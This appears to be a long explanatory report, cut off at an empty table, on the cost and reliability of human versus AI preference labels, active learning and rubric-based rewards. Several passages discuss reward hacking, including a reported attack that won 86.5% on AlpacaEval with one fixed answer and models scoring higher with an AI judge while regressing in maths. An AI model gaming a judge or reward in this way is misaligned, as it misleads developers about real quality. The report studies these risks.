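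AI raters' preference for long answers is harder to correct. In *Direct Nash Optimization*, the model's average answer grew from 162 words to 671 after the first round of training, although the rating instructions reserved the top score for concise answers. The average fell to 361 words after the second round. The training method also tends to lengthen answers, so the AI rater isn't the only cause. Human raters also prefer longer answers. When Lee and colleagues adjusted for length, the win rate of summaries trained on AI labels fell from 71% to 59%, and that of summaries trained on human labels fell from 73% to 61%.

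Language models also tend to prefer their own writing. In research by Li and colleagues, cited by Tsai and colleagues, AI judges favoured models trained on data that the judge or a related model had produced. Li's measure of this favouritism averaged about 24% when the same model produced the data and judged the result, and 3% to 9% when the two models were only from the same family. Using a rater from a different developer should reduce the problem. The final test needs yet another judge, preferably people.

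An AI rater that shares the trained model's mistakes can't correct them. If both models have learned that a harmless pair of drugs is dangerous, the rater will reward the wrong warning and training will make it more common. Lee and colleagues got good results when the rater and the trained model were identical, but on tasks where the rater mainly had to recognise a clear and helpful answer. There is less reason to expect this to work for facts that the model doesn't know.

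Voting among several AI raters helps only if their mistakes differ. In the hate-speech study, two models were each run in two setups, and in every case they marked comments about border control as hostile more often than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points. A majority vote would have repeated the error. The error hardly affected the overall scores because few comments were about border control, so a developer looking only at the average would have missed it.

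Training can also produce answers that the AI rater scores highly but that are no better. Zheng and colleagues, cited by Tsai and colleagues, built a program that gave the same specially written answer to every question and achieved a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a widely used test with an AI judge. That was a deliberate attack, but ordinary training can have a similar effect. In *Direct Nash Optimization*, the model's AlpacaEval win rate rose from 7% to 25%, while its score on school mathematics problems fell from 63.5% to 54.2%. The training wasn't aimed at mathematics, so the fall doesn't prove that the model was exploiting its rater, but it does show that a model can get worse at one task while its score from an AI judge rises.

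### Noisy people and biased models

Lambert offers a rule of thumb: human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. Noise means errors that differ from one judgement to the next and shrink in an average. Bias means errors in the same direction, which remain however many labels the developer buys. With n independent judgements, the expected squared error of an estimated share is at most

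error² = bias² + 0.25 ÷ n

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of users prefer short answers. An AI rater biased by 5 percentage points will still be 5 points off after a million judgements. Unbiased human raters reach the same typical error with 100 judgements, which cost $150. If the AI rater is only 2 points off, matching it takes 625 human judgements, which cost $938. AI feedback is therefore a good choice when its bias is small or the budget is tight, but not when the developer needs a precise answer about what people want.

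There is fairly good evidence that AI raters make systematic errors, such as the border-control errors and the preference for a model's own style. The evidence that their ratings have low noise is weaker, because small models changed their verdict in more than half of all pairs when the order of the answers changed.

The rule is less convincing about people. Anthropic's early raters consistently rewarded evasive answers because of how the team had asked the question. Readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment accepted most of the well-argued wrong answers, and lay people share misconceptions about medicine. A representative group of people is almost by definition unbiased about what people prefer. But when the goal is to learn which answer is true, people can be as biased as a language model, and a strong model may be the better judge.

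### Matching experts in medicine and law

Lee and colleagues argue that trained human experts should remain the gold standard in medicine, law and employment, where an AI rater's biases could do serious harm. But experts disagree with each other, which limits how well any AI rater can score when it is compared with them. A physician is right about 87% of the time, by the earlier estimate from HealthBench, so even a perfect AI rater would agree with a single physician in only about 87% of cases. An AI rater that was right 80% of the time would still agree in 72% of cases, if its mistakes were independent of the physician's.

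OpenAI reported in 2025 that its AI grader for HealthBench agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. OpenAI has an interest in this result because it sells the grader and uses the test to promote its models. The grader was also only checking whether an answer met a criterion that a physician had already written, which is easier than choosing the better of two medical answers without written criteria.

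Percentage agreement can be very misleading. Physicians marked most criteria as met, so a program that marked every criterion as met, without reading the answer, would agree with a physician about as often as a second physician does. Its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be zero, compared with about 0.37 for the physicians. A developer buying an AI rater for medicine should therefore ask for a measure that corrects for chance, calculated on cases that several physicians have also judged.

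In law, experts in PRBench agreed on whether answers met the criteria with a kappa of 0.589, so an AI rater would have to do considerably better than in medicine to match them. Matching them would still not make it a safe replacement, because it could agree with lawyers on most questions but consistently apply the wrong state's rule on non-compete clauses, and that error would barely lower its overall kappa.

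### Whether people are still needed

The best argument for full replacement is that AI labels have matched human ones in controlled experiments, even with models much weaker than today's. Lee and colleagues also tried combining both kinds of label on summaries and found no improvement over human labels alone. Raters' pay stays roughly constant while language models get better and cheaper, so the case for AI feedback gets stronger each year. Lambert advises newcomers to try AI feedback first.

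Lambert expects that AI ratings will never completely replace human data. Academic experiments show similar results from the two, but he reports that leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. They may have found benefits that public tests don't measure, such as finer control over how a product behaves. They may also keep buying human data out of caution. Lambert notes that nobody has studied the right balance of human and AI data across a broad range of subjects.

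Companies on both sides have a commercial interest, so their statements deserve some scepticism. Mercor's chief executive describes a shortage of experts, and the company earns money when developers hire them. Google and Anthropic, whose researchers produced the early results in favour of AI feedback, sell language models. The experiments are more informative than the sales claims, but they mostly concern summaries, everyday helpfulness and obvious harms, so they provide little support for removing doctors and lawyers from the process.

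Hakimi and colleagues think that AI labels can replace most human training labels for tasks like theirs, but that people remain essential for testing the result. Based on the cost breakdown above, the human test set in their study cost about seven times as much as all the AI labels.

### What the human checks cost

A developer needs about 1,067 pairs with trusted labels to measure, to within 3 percentage points, how often an AI rater agrees with people, according to the formula used earlier for surveying user groups. In the earlier examples, a label costs $4.50 when three generalists rate the pair, and $122.63 when two specialists rate it and a third settles disagreements.

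| | General questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 AI comparisons, both orders | $2,200 | $2,200 |
| Human check of 1,067 pairs | $4,800 | $131,000 |
| Total with AI raters | $7,000 | $133,000 |
| 100,000 comparisons by people, one judgement each | $150,000 | $5,625,000 |

AI feedback still saves more than 95% in both cases, but most of the remaining cost is for people, and for medical questions almost all of it is. Halving the price of the AI rater would save the developer $1,100, while halving the number of expert checks would save about $65,000.

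The developer should repeat the check after changing the AI rater or its instructions, and after training has substantially changed the model's answers. It also needs people to test the finished model. Bai and colleagues collected 18,409 human comparisons to test theirs. At $1.50 each, these would cost about $27,600, nearly 14 times the total price of the AI labels at 1.1 cents each.

A random sample can also miss a problem in one topic. Hakimi and colleagues identified 22 topics, and 1,067 pairs spread evenly over that many would leave about 48 for each, with a margin of error of 14 percentage points. That would be enough to detect an error as large as the one on border control, but not a bias of five points. Checking every topic to within 5 points would take about 8,450 pairs, which would cost $38,000 with generalists and just over $1 million with specialists.

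## Asking humans fewer questions

After a developer switches to AI raters, most of the remaining spending goes to people, so it makes sense to get more out of each human judgement. The developer can pick the comparisons that are likely to teach the reward model most, or let an AI rater label the easy pairs and pay people to label only the difficult ones. The largest reported reductions in the number of human labels exceed 90%. In most of these experiments, however, the choices came from a language model, a reward model or an existing dataset rather than from new human judgements.

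### Which comparisons teach the most

Many randomly chosen comparisons waste money. The two answers may say the same thing in different words, or one may be so poor that the reward model can already predict the rater's choice. Active learning means choosing questions by how much their answers are likely to improve a model. One popular version asks raters about cases where several copies of the reward model disagree. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces this version to work from 2017.

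A simple case shows what makes a comparison useful. Suppose answers differ in only one quality, such as clarity, and the reward model has to learn how much weight raters give it. A standard measure called Fisher information describes how precisely one comparison pins down that weight:

information = x² × p × (1 − p)

Here x is the difference in clarity between the two answers, and p is the probability that a rater picks the clearer one. If the true weight is 1, a difference of 0.5 gives p = 62% and information of 0.06. A difference of 2.4 gives p = 92% and information of 0.44, the highest possible value. A difference of 6 gives p = 99.8% but information of only 0.09. We therefore learn little about what raters value from comparing answers that are nearly identical or so unequal that the choice is predictable.

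Real reward models track thousands of qualities, but the same principle applies. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use Fisher information to select pairs and conclude that the best pairs differ moderately in score and cover a wide variety of answers. Their method became considerably more efficient when it could pair answers to different prompts, but this would slow raters down because they would have to read two prompts for each comparison.

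Developers can select prompts as well as answers. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) shows that picking prompts at random can waste labels and proposes an algorithm that chooses prompts during training.

### How Google DeepMind's method works

Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) make the most ambitious claim in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, for which they trained Gemma, a language model with 9 billion parameters. For each prompt, Gemma writes 16 answers, which can form 120 pairs, and the method has to find the pair most worth a rater's time.

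To do this, the team added 100 small networks to the reward model. Each starts from different random values and makes its own prediction of what a rater would choose. Their predictions tend to match on comparisons similar to those they were trained on and differ on unfamiliar ones. The networks increase the reward model's size by less than 5%, because all 100 share its main body.

The method selects the pair whose predicted choice varies most across the 100 networks, rather than the pair whose average prediction is closest to 50%. If every network predicts a 50% chance that answer A wins, a rater's choice would do little to improve them. If half predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is also 50%, but a rater's choice would show which half is wrong.

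In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative was "positive" and "Neutral", where the rater has to choose between two different answers.

After every 64 choices, the method updates the reward model, the 100 networks and Gemma itself, so the next answers come from a slightly better model. Gemma trains on the pairs that raters compared and on pairs that only the reward model scored, usually the best and worst of the 16 answers. With earlier methods of this kind, performance improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number to each training signal, which makes the model slightly more likely to repeat the answers it trains on.

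With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the method matched ordinary offline training with 200,000. In offline training, the starting model writes all the answers, and neither it nor the reward model changes until the developer has collected every comparison. At $1.50 per comparison, the bill would fall from $300,000 to less than $30,000. Writing 16 answers instead of two and updating the models frequently both take more computing, but at the token prices used earlier, the extra answers would cost well under a dollar per comparison.

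Part of the tenfold gain probably comes from frequent updating, which many developers already do to some extent. Versions that updated the model during collection but chose pairs at random also did much better than offline training. A developer that collects comparisons in weekly batches, as Meta did for Llama 2, should therefore expect to save less than 90%.

### From tenfold to a thousandfold

Asghari and colleagues project that the gain would grow to 1,000-fold at a million labels. They fitted the following curve to each method's results:

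w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here w is the share of comparisons the trained model wins against the starting model, and n is the number of labels. The constant a is the number of labels at which the curve passes 50%, and b determines how quickly the remaining losses shrink.

To find the gain, set the curves for the two methods equal. If the new method has constants a and b and offline training has A and B, then offline training needs

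m = A × (n/a)^(b/B)

labels to match n labels with the new method. The gain is m/n, which grows in proportion to n^(b/B − 1). Going from 20,000 to a million labels multiplies n by 50 and, according to the projection, multiplies the gain by about 100. This requires b to be about 2.2 times as large as B.

The projection is very sensitive to that ratio. If b were twice as large as B, the gain at a million labels would be 500-fold, and if it were 1.5 times as large, about 70-fold. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts with one choice for each, so the billion labels that offline training would supposedly need are 5,000 times the number in the experiment. The win rate can also approach 100% under the formula, but real preferences are partly a matter of taste, so the curve may flatten long before that.

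Even if the projection is right, it doesn't mean a developer would save 99.9% of its budget. With made-up values of a = 1,000 and b = 0.2, the new method would win 87% of comparisons after a million labels. Offline training would win 76% with the same million labels and would need a billion to reach 87%. No developer would spend $1.5 billion on a billion labels to gain 11 percentage points. Most of the thousandfold gain reflects how little offline training improves with more data.

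A more immediate problem is that the human choices were simulated by a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model, and trained on real human feedback. The team argues that this makes the test more realistic because the simulator's choices are more complex than anything the small Gemma model could produce. But human raters get tired, misread questions and apply different standards from one day to the next, and the simulator doesn't reproduce these errors. It was also used to judge the final results, so the experiment can't show whether people would prefer the trained model to the same extent.

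Asghari and colleagues put the gains in earlier work at two- to fivefold, on a much narrower range of prompts. Until someone repeats the larger result with real raters, a developer making a budget would be safer planning for the 50% to 80% saving that those earlier gains imply.

### Uncertain pairs or unequal pairs

Other researchers disagree about which pairs to choose. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 open-weight models answer each prompt and tested several ways of choosing two of the answers to compare. Their two new methods look for pairs in which one answer is likely to be much better than the other. These methods produced better results than choosing the most uncertain pair, and matched or beat fixed selection methods with as little as one sixth of the labelled data.

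The teams may disagree partly because they use the labels differently. DPO, the main training method in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs, so each pair has to be a good example of what to do and what to avoid. At Google DeepMind, raters' choices on uncertain pairs improve the reward model, which then finds clear examples for the language model by itself. This can't be the whole explanation, because the unequal pairs also produced better reward models in Melikidze and colleagues' tests.

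The choice of pairs also affects the price of each label. A rater can usually judge a pair quickly and correctly when one response is much better than the other, while an uncertain pair may need careful reading or a second opinion. Cutting the number of comparisons sixfold with easy pairs could therefore save as much money as cutting it tenfold with difficult ones. Melikidze and colleagues cite the high cost of expert labels as a reason for their work, but they used a language model to label the pairs in their experiments, so they didn't measure how long people would take.

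Selecting too narrowly can also make the model stop producing a style of answer after a few early comparisons go badly for it, so raters never get a chance to correct the mistake. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) give the model a bonus for exploring kinds of answers that past comparisons have hardly covered. They report better results than several existing methods, which suggests that a developer should spend some of its budget on unfamiliar answers even when they look unpromising.

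### Sending only the doubtful pairs to people

A developer can save more by letting an AI rater label most pairs. Lambert writes that later research favours sending challenging items to people and most of the rest to an AI rater. The difficulty is identifying the challenging items without paying someone to look at all of them.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, uses a reward model to find the AI rater's likely mistakes. GPT-4o first labels every pair of answers. A reward model trains on these labels, then scores both answers in each pair. If the answer GPT-4o chose scores much higher than the one it rejected, the label fits the general pattern. If the scores are close, or the rejected answer scores higher, GPT-4o may have been wrong.

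The method automatically reverses the most suspicious labels and sends people the next most suspicious ones. It then trains a new reward model on the human labels, each counted four times, and on the AI labels that fit the pattern best. It leaves out many of the doubtful AI labels in between. After several rounds, the final reward model relabels the whole dataset.

Xu and colleagues tested this on 161,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harm, and on 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used a random quarter of each dataset, and in each round they collected human labels for 4% of that quarter, or 1% of the full dataset. In total, they used about 9,700 human labels for HH-RLHF (6% of the full dataset) and 6,500 for the summaries (7%). The reward model's accuracy on new pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6% for HH-RLHF and from 78.8% to 88.0% for the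 summaries.

The team then trained a small language model on each set of labels. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred each model's answers to those of a model trained only on example answers.

| Labels used for training | HH-RLHF | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus 6% to 7% human labels, using RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
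| All human labels, original | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| All human labels, after correction | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The last two rows show a serious weakness in the experiment. When the method called for a human label, Xu and colleagues looked it up in the dataset instead of hiring raters. They had already corrected what they took to be human errors in the dataset by training a reward model on all the original labels and reversing every label that didn't match the model's prediction. This reversed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in the summaries.

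The table shows that the correction improved the labels. But each of the 9,700 "human" labels depended partly on a reward model trained on all 161,000 human labels, so the experiment doesn't show that a developer starting with no human data could get the same result from 6% of the labels. The corrected labels are also unusually easy for another reward model to learn, because they already fit a pattern that a reward model learned.

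Xu and colleagues made the correction because mistaken human labels in the original data ended up among the hard pairs that RLTHF selects, so the method would have spent much of its budget on bad labels. They argue that raters with fewer pairs to judge would be more careful. That is plausible, but a real project would still have to deal with some of these mistakes.

Choosing the right pairs explains only part of the improvement. Each chosen human label improved accuracy 15.9 times as much as a randomly placed one on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as much on the summaries. But GPT-4o was wrong on about a quarter of the HH-RLHF pairs, so a randomly placed human label corrects a mistake about one time in four. Even perfect targeting could therefore correct only about four times as many mistakes per label.

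In a further test with GPT-4o mini, a weaker AI rater, the full method raised accuracy on HH-RLHF from 75.0% to 87.7% after five rounds. The gain depended on both the human labels and how they were combined with the AI labels. Without the extra weight on human labels and the removal of doubtful AI labels, accuracy reached only 75.8%. Removing the human labels instead left it at 75.7%. A developer that sends difficult pairs to people, but then mixes their labels with thousands of unreliable ones without weighting or filtering, may see almost no benefit.

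### Using human labels to guide AI raters

To build Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models, Liu and colleagues started with 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, many with unreliable labels. People checked a small share of the pairs, and the team used their labels to test the reward model and to give the AI raters examples.

The first stage had eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. In each round, the team tested the current reward model on pairs that people had checked. For each pair where the model chose the wrong answer, the system looked for up to eight similar unchecked pairs. Where the model chose the correct answer with probability p, the system looked for 8 × (1 − p) similar pairs, rounded up, so a probability of 60% led to four more pairs and 90% to one.

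Several AI raters then labelled these new pairs. Their prompts included similar pairs with human labels, so they could follow the human standard. The paper calls the amount of human labelling modest. Checking all million pairs by hand would take more than six years at, say, 3,000 a week.

The second stage involved no people. If the reward model from the first stage agreed with a pair's original label, the system accepted the label without using the AI raters. Otherwise, the AI raters chose the label, again using human-labelled examples. The team also filtered the pairs with a second reward model, trained only on pairs that people had checked, and ended up with 26 million pairs.

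The best model trained on these pairs has 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8 points on seven tests of reward models. The best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. Even a version with 1.7 billion parameters reached 75.2. In an earlier trial, a model trained on just 290,000 of the curated pairs beat the previous best open model.

Liu and colleagues measured what people contributed in the first round. Filtering the data improved the average score by 2.3 points when people did it, but by only 0.1 points when AI raters did, which could be chance. Showing the AI raters similar human-labelled pairs improved the score by 0.9 points over AI labelling alone, recovering part of the benefit without additional human work.

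This seems to conflict with the experiments in which AI labels did as well as human ones. One likely reason is that language models had already labelled much of the public data, so more AI labels added little. The team also couldn't afford to label with the most advanced reasoning models of 2025. Today's AI raters might narrow the gap, and prices have fallen enough that the test is worth repeating.

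How people worked mattered even more than whether they were involved. When raters saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had a description of what the user probably wanted, and 3.2 points when they also had search engines, language models and the full set of instructions. The three groups of pairs differed slightly in quality, so the first two gains may not be very different, but the third is clearly larger. A developer that cuts the number of human labels should probably spend some of the savings on better tools and more time per label.

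However, the method depends on more human work than the low workload suggests. Other organisations had already paid people for some of the public comparisons, all of which went into the first stage. A developer working in a new language or a medical specialty might not find such a collection to start from.

### What the saving is worth

The table applies the 6% figure from *RLTHF* to the 161,000 comparisons in HH-RLHF, using the earlier prices of $1.50 for a generalist's judgement, $56.25 for a specialist's and 2.2 cents for an AI comparison run in both orders.

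| | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| People label every pair | $241,500 | $9,056,000 |
| People label 6% | $14,500 | $543,400 |
| AI rater labels every pair | $3,500 | $3,500 |
| Total with both | $18,000 | $546,900 |
| Saving | $223,500 | $8,509,000 |

These savings assume that every human label costs the same, but the selected pairs are the difficult ones. If a specialist needs 30 minutes for each pair instead of 15, the human labels cost $1.09 million. The labels may also be less reliable. By the earlier estimate from HealthBench, a physician's judgement provides 0.63 bits of information on a clear question and 0.35 bits when the question lacks important details. Matching the information from clear questions would take 1.8 times as many labels and raise the cost to about $1.96 million. That still saves 78%, but it is more than three times the expected cost.

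Fixed costs reduce the saving most when the raters are generalists. If instructions and an interface cost $50,000, they add 31 cents to each comparison when people label all 161,000 pairs and $5.18 when they label 6%. Including these costs, the saving with generalists falls from 93% to 77%. With specialists it stays at about 93%, because $50,000 is small next to their pay. Unlike the fixed costs, screening costs fall when people label fewer pairs, since the developer needs far fewer doctors.

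### Waiting for raters

Google DeepMind's method updates the model after every 64 choices, so 20,000 choices require about 313 updates. A simulator supplies these choices immediately, but vendors usually deliver human choices once a week. At one update a week, training would take six years.

The developer would need raters who work live and wait while the model updates and writes new answers. If each wait lasts five minutes, a generalist who needs three minutes per judgement would have to be paid for eight, which raises the price per comparison from $1.50 to $4.00. The 20,000 comparisons would cost $80,000 instead of $30,000, and the saving compared with 200,000 ordinary comparisons would fall from 90% to 73%. For specialists, who already take 15 minutes, the wait adds only a third to the price, but finding 64 cardiologists who are free at the same time is much harder than finding 64 generalists.

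With larger batches, raters spend less time waiting for updates, but the developer has fewer chances to adapt its questions. Xu and colleagues found that spreading human labels over several rounds improved accuracy by up to 4.2 points compared with collecting them all at once. Very small batches brought no clear further benefit, so they recommend splitting the budget into about two batches, which is easy to fit into an ordinary vendor contract. Raters can also work on another project during an update, which would avoid most of the pay for idle time.

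### Mistakes that never reach a person

The most serious risk is that people never see the AI rater's confident mistakes. RLTHF looks for labels that don't fit the general pattern, but a mistake the AI rater makes every time becomes part of that pattern. If the AI rater always applies the wrong state's rule on non-compete clauses, as in the earlier example, the reward model learns this preference and the wrong labels look reliable. If the AI rater does occasionally get such a case right, the correct label looks suspicious, and the method may even reverse it automatically.

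Xu and colleagues check some of the confident labels, but these make up less than 0.1% of the dataset, or at most 161 pairs in HH-RLHF. If 2% of the pairs were about non-compete clauses, the sample would contain about three of them, too few to stand out.

A small error rate can also produce many mistakes. If people label 6% of the 161,000 pairs, they never see the other 151,000 or so. If 5% of the labels on those pairs were wrong, the dataset would contain roughly 7,600 unnoticed mistakes, compared with about 9,700 human labels.

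The 100 networks in Google DeepMind's method have a similar weakness. They share the main body of one reward model, so they can all make the same wrong prediction with confidence. The method would then rarely send that kind of answer to a rater.

The best protection is to send people some randomly chosen pairs as well as the ones a model selects. A tenth of the human budget would pay for about 970 random checks, for $1,450 with generalists or $54,000 with specialists. Dividing these checks by topic would make mistakes like the one about non-compete clauses much easier to find.

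### Whether the savings apply to specialists

None of the four main experiments had experts such as doctors or lawyers compare answers. Only Liu and colleagues collected new human judgements, and they used trained raters rather than people with professional qualifications in the subject. The earlier study with a $100 budget used five experts, but they wrote answers instead of comparing them.

Asking fewer questions saves the most money with specialists, because each avoided judgement saves $56.25 instead of $1.50. But specialists' disagreements make it harder to choose which questions to ask. A method that selects uncertain pairs may keep choosing ones that doctors disagree on because the patient's age or medication is missing. Paying another doctor to judge such a pair would add little until someone fills in the missing details.

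A developer could test the method in a small trial before changing its whole process. Specialists could judge 500 pairs that the method selects and 500 random ones, and the developer could then train a reward model on each set and compare the two models on a separate test set. The 1,000 judgements would cost about $56,000, plus the cost of the test set. The developer should also record how long each judgement takes, because the selected pairs save money only if they improve the model more per hour of a specialist's time than random pairs do.

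## Replacing comparisons with written criteria, automatic checks and user feedback

A specialist who compares two answers supplies one judgement, and the next pair costs the developer another $56.25. A specialist who writes a rubric for a prompt charges once. An AI rater can then apply the rubric to every answer the model writes to that prompt, which turns the specialist's fee into a fixed cost:

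cost per graded answer = (price of the rubric ÷ number of answers graded) + AI rater's fee

A $500 rubric used to grade 1,000 answers costs 50 cents per answer. At the token prices used earlier, an AI rater adds about 1.1 cents per answer if it checks the whole rubric at once, or 6 cents if it checks 20 criteria separately, reading 1,000 tokens and writing 100 for each. Grading each answer therefore costs 51 to 56 cents, about a hundredth of the price of a specialist's judgement.

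A single training run may use each rubric far less often, though. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on about 320 prompts with expert-curated criteria. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt in each of five passes, so the AI rater used each rubric to grade about 40 answers. The rater cost about $12 in total, or a tenth of a cent per answer. If the rubrics had cost $500 each, they would have totaled $160,000. More passes wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the model did best on separate test prompts halfway through training.

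| Answers graded with one $500 rubric | Rubric cost per answer | Total with AI rater at 1.1 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (8 answers in each of 5 passes) | $12.50 | $12.51 |
| 320 (64 answers in each of 5 passes) | $1.56 | $1.57 |
| 1,000 | $0.50 | $0.51 |

Developers can also reuse a rubric for later models because it describes what the prompt requires. It stays useful until models meet nearly all its criteria. Comparisons concern one model's answers, so they lose value as models change.

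The cost of comparisons is also spread over many answers, because a reward model trained on them can score answers to any prompt, whereas a rubric usually covers only one prompt. A budget of $500,000 buys 1,000 rubrics at $500 each or about 8,900 specialist comparisons. The price per graded answer doesn't show which purchase produces the better model.

### How training on a rubric works

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models on rubrics for medical and scientific questions. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky.

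| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Uses the correct formula | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 units over the first four hours | 5 |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | 4 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 3 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values correctly | 3 |
| Explains what the blood values mean | 2 |

For each criterion, the AI rater returns 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

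reward = Σ (weight × verdict) ÷ Σ weights

The weights add up to 22, excluding a small penalty in the original rubric. An answer that only recommends the safe dose scores 5/22, or 23%. An answer that uses the formula and the patient's values correctly but recommends all 780 units at once scores 8/22, or 36%. The dangerous answer gets the higher reward because of how the scores are combined.

During training, the model wrote 16 answers to each question. A reinforcement learning algorithm made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Gunjal and colleagues also tested a version in which the AI rater saw all the criteria and chose one overall mark from 1 to 10, instead of the mark being calculated by a fixed sum. This version worked best. Its relative gains over training on marks given without a rubric were up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond,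 a set of multiple-choice science questions.

Another experiment compared rubrics written by physicians with rubrics written by a language model. All the models in the experiment started from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| AI marks without a rubric | 23.9% |
| AI marks, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
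| AI-written rubrics, no reference answers | 32.0% |
| AI-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9% |
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |

Giving the AI rater a reference answer brought most of the improvement. Rubrics that a language model wrote without seeing a reference answer added almost nothing more, while rubrics based on reference answers did about as well as the physicians' rubrics. A developer might therefore pay an expert to write a good answer and have a language model turn it into criteria.

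Gunjal and colleagues work for Scale AI, which sells human data. They used the same small AI rater, GPT-4o-mini, for training and for the main tests, so some of the gain may come from learning what that rater accepts. They also didn't test a reward model trained on physicians' comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show how to spend the $500,000.

### Whether a language model can write the rubric

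Language models write much worse rubrics than people do when given only the prompt. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers and had people write criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers. Two annotators worked independently, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. AI raters picked the better answer about 58% of the time with rubrics they had written themselves and about 85% with the human ones. The team chose difficult pairs, in which the worse answer was often longer, better formatted or more confident, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary answers.

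A later method almost closed this gap. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare pairs of answers with known human preferences and write criteria that separated the better answer from the worse one. The method stores these criteria, learns which ones suit which prompts, and adds new ones where it still ranks a pair wrongly or with little confidence. Accuracy on RubricBench rose from 59.0% to 82.8%, compared with 83.1% for human-written rubrics. On safety questions, however, accuracy reached only 83.8%, compared with 92.5% for the human rubrics.

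The method needs no human-written rubrics, but it was trained on about 36,600 pairs from Nvidia's HelpSteer3 dataset. At the earlier price of $4.50 per pair, those labels would have cost about $165,000. Some of RubricBench's pairs also come from HelpSteer3. The team removed overlapping text, but the method may still have learned the habits of the raters who labelled part of the test. A developer entering a new medical specialty would first have to buy comparisons to train the method on.

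*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) uses answers from a strong and a weak model instead of human preferences. A language model drafts five rubrics, and the method keeps the one whose criteria the strong model's answers meet more often than the weak model's. It then looks for gaps by writing deliberately poor answers that the rubric might miss, and removes criteria that favour the weak model or that an evasive answer could satisfy.

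To test the rubrics, the team ranked answers from eight models twice, once with these rubrics and once with rubrics written by experts. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.39 for HealthBench and 0.52 for PRBench, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. The rankings often differed even though the method was given expert-written answers or reasoning for these prompts. Training a small model on the method's rubrics still raised its HealthBench score by 20.5% relative to its starting point.

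Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the generated rubrics and claim that this still saves an enormous amount of time, but they don't measure how much. They work for Handshake AI, a company that recruits experts for AI developers, so they have an interest in both the software and the reviewers.

Reviewing criteria can take substantial work. For *OfficeTown* (2026), a test of office tasks, 71 experts made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split criteria, and the final test had 406 tasks. For *Xpertbench* (2026), a language model drafted each rubric from an expert's reference answer, and an expert then developed the detailed criteria and weights. At least one more expert reviewed each rubric, and senior experts spot-checked about 30% of the tasks. Each task still needed two or three specialists, though the draft may have saved them some writing.

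### Checks that need no rater

A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks each answer, so no person or AI rater has to judge it. The developer supplies a mathematics problem with a known result or a programming task with tests, and each check costs almost nothing. Gunjal and colleagues treat a verifiable reward as a rubric with a single criterion, which an answer either meets or doesn't.

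Mathematics and code suit this method because checking a solution is often much easier than finding it. Medical and legal advice usually has no such check. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) points out that a good medical answer has to be correct, complete, relevant and safe at the same time. A patient's recovery would be a poor check because it may take weeks and people sometimes recover despite bad advice. A contract clause may go untested until a dispute reaches court years later.

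A program can still check some parts of professional work, such as whether a calculated dose matches the right number or whether a case the model cites exists. It can't easily tell whether the case supports the argument, so developers can use rubrics for questions like that. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes research in which combining automatic checks with rubrics worked better than using either alone.

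Pass-or-fail checks also waste attempts. Training learns from differences between answers to the same prompt, so it learns nothing if all of them pass or all of them fail. If each of G attempts passes independently with probability p, the chance of this is

P(no difference) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

With a pass-or-fail reward, a group of eight attempts teaches the model nothing if all eight pass or all eight fail. This happens in 43% of groups when the pass rate is 10%, and in 66% when it is 95%. A rubric gives partial credit, so a near miss can score higher than a hopeless answer. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, found that rewards differed within 44% of groups when they combined a rubric with automatic measures, compared with 6.5% for a pass-or-fail reward.

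### What tasks and environments cost

For tasks that require a model to act, the developer also needs an environment, which is a simulated workplace such as a copy of a website or a spreadsheet program. For the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain asked 18 people at start-ups and AI developers about prices. Several of them sell tasks or environments, and no published contracts support the prices they gave.

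| Item | Reported price | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
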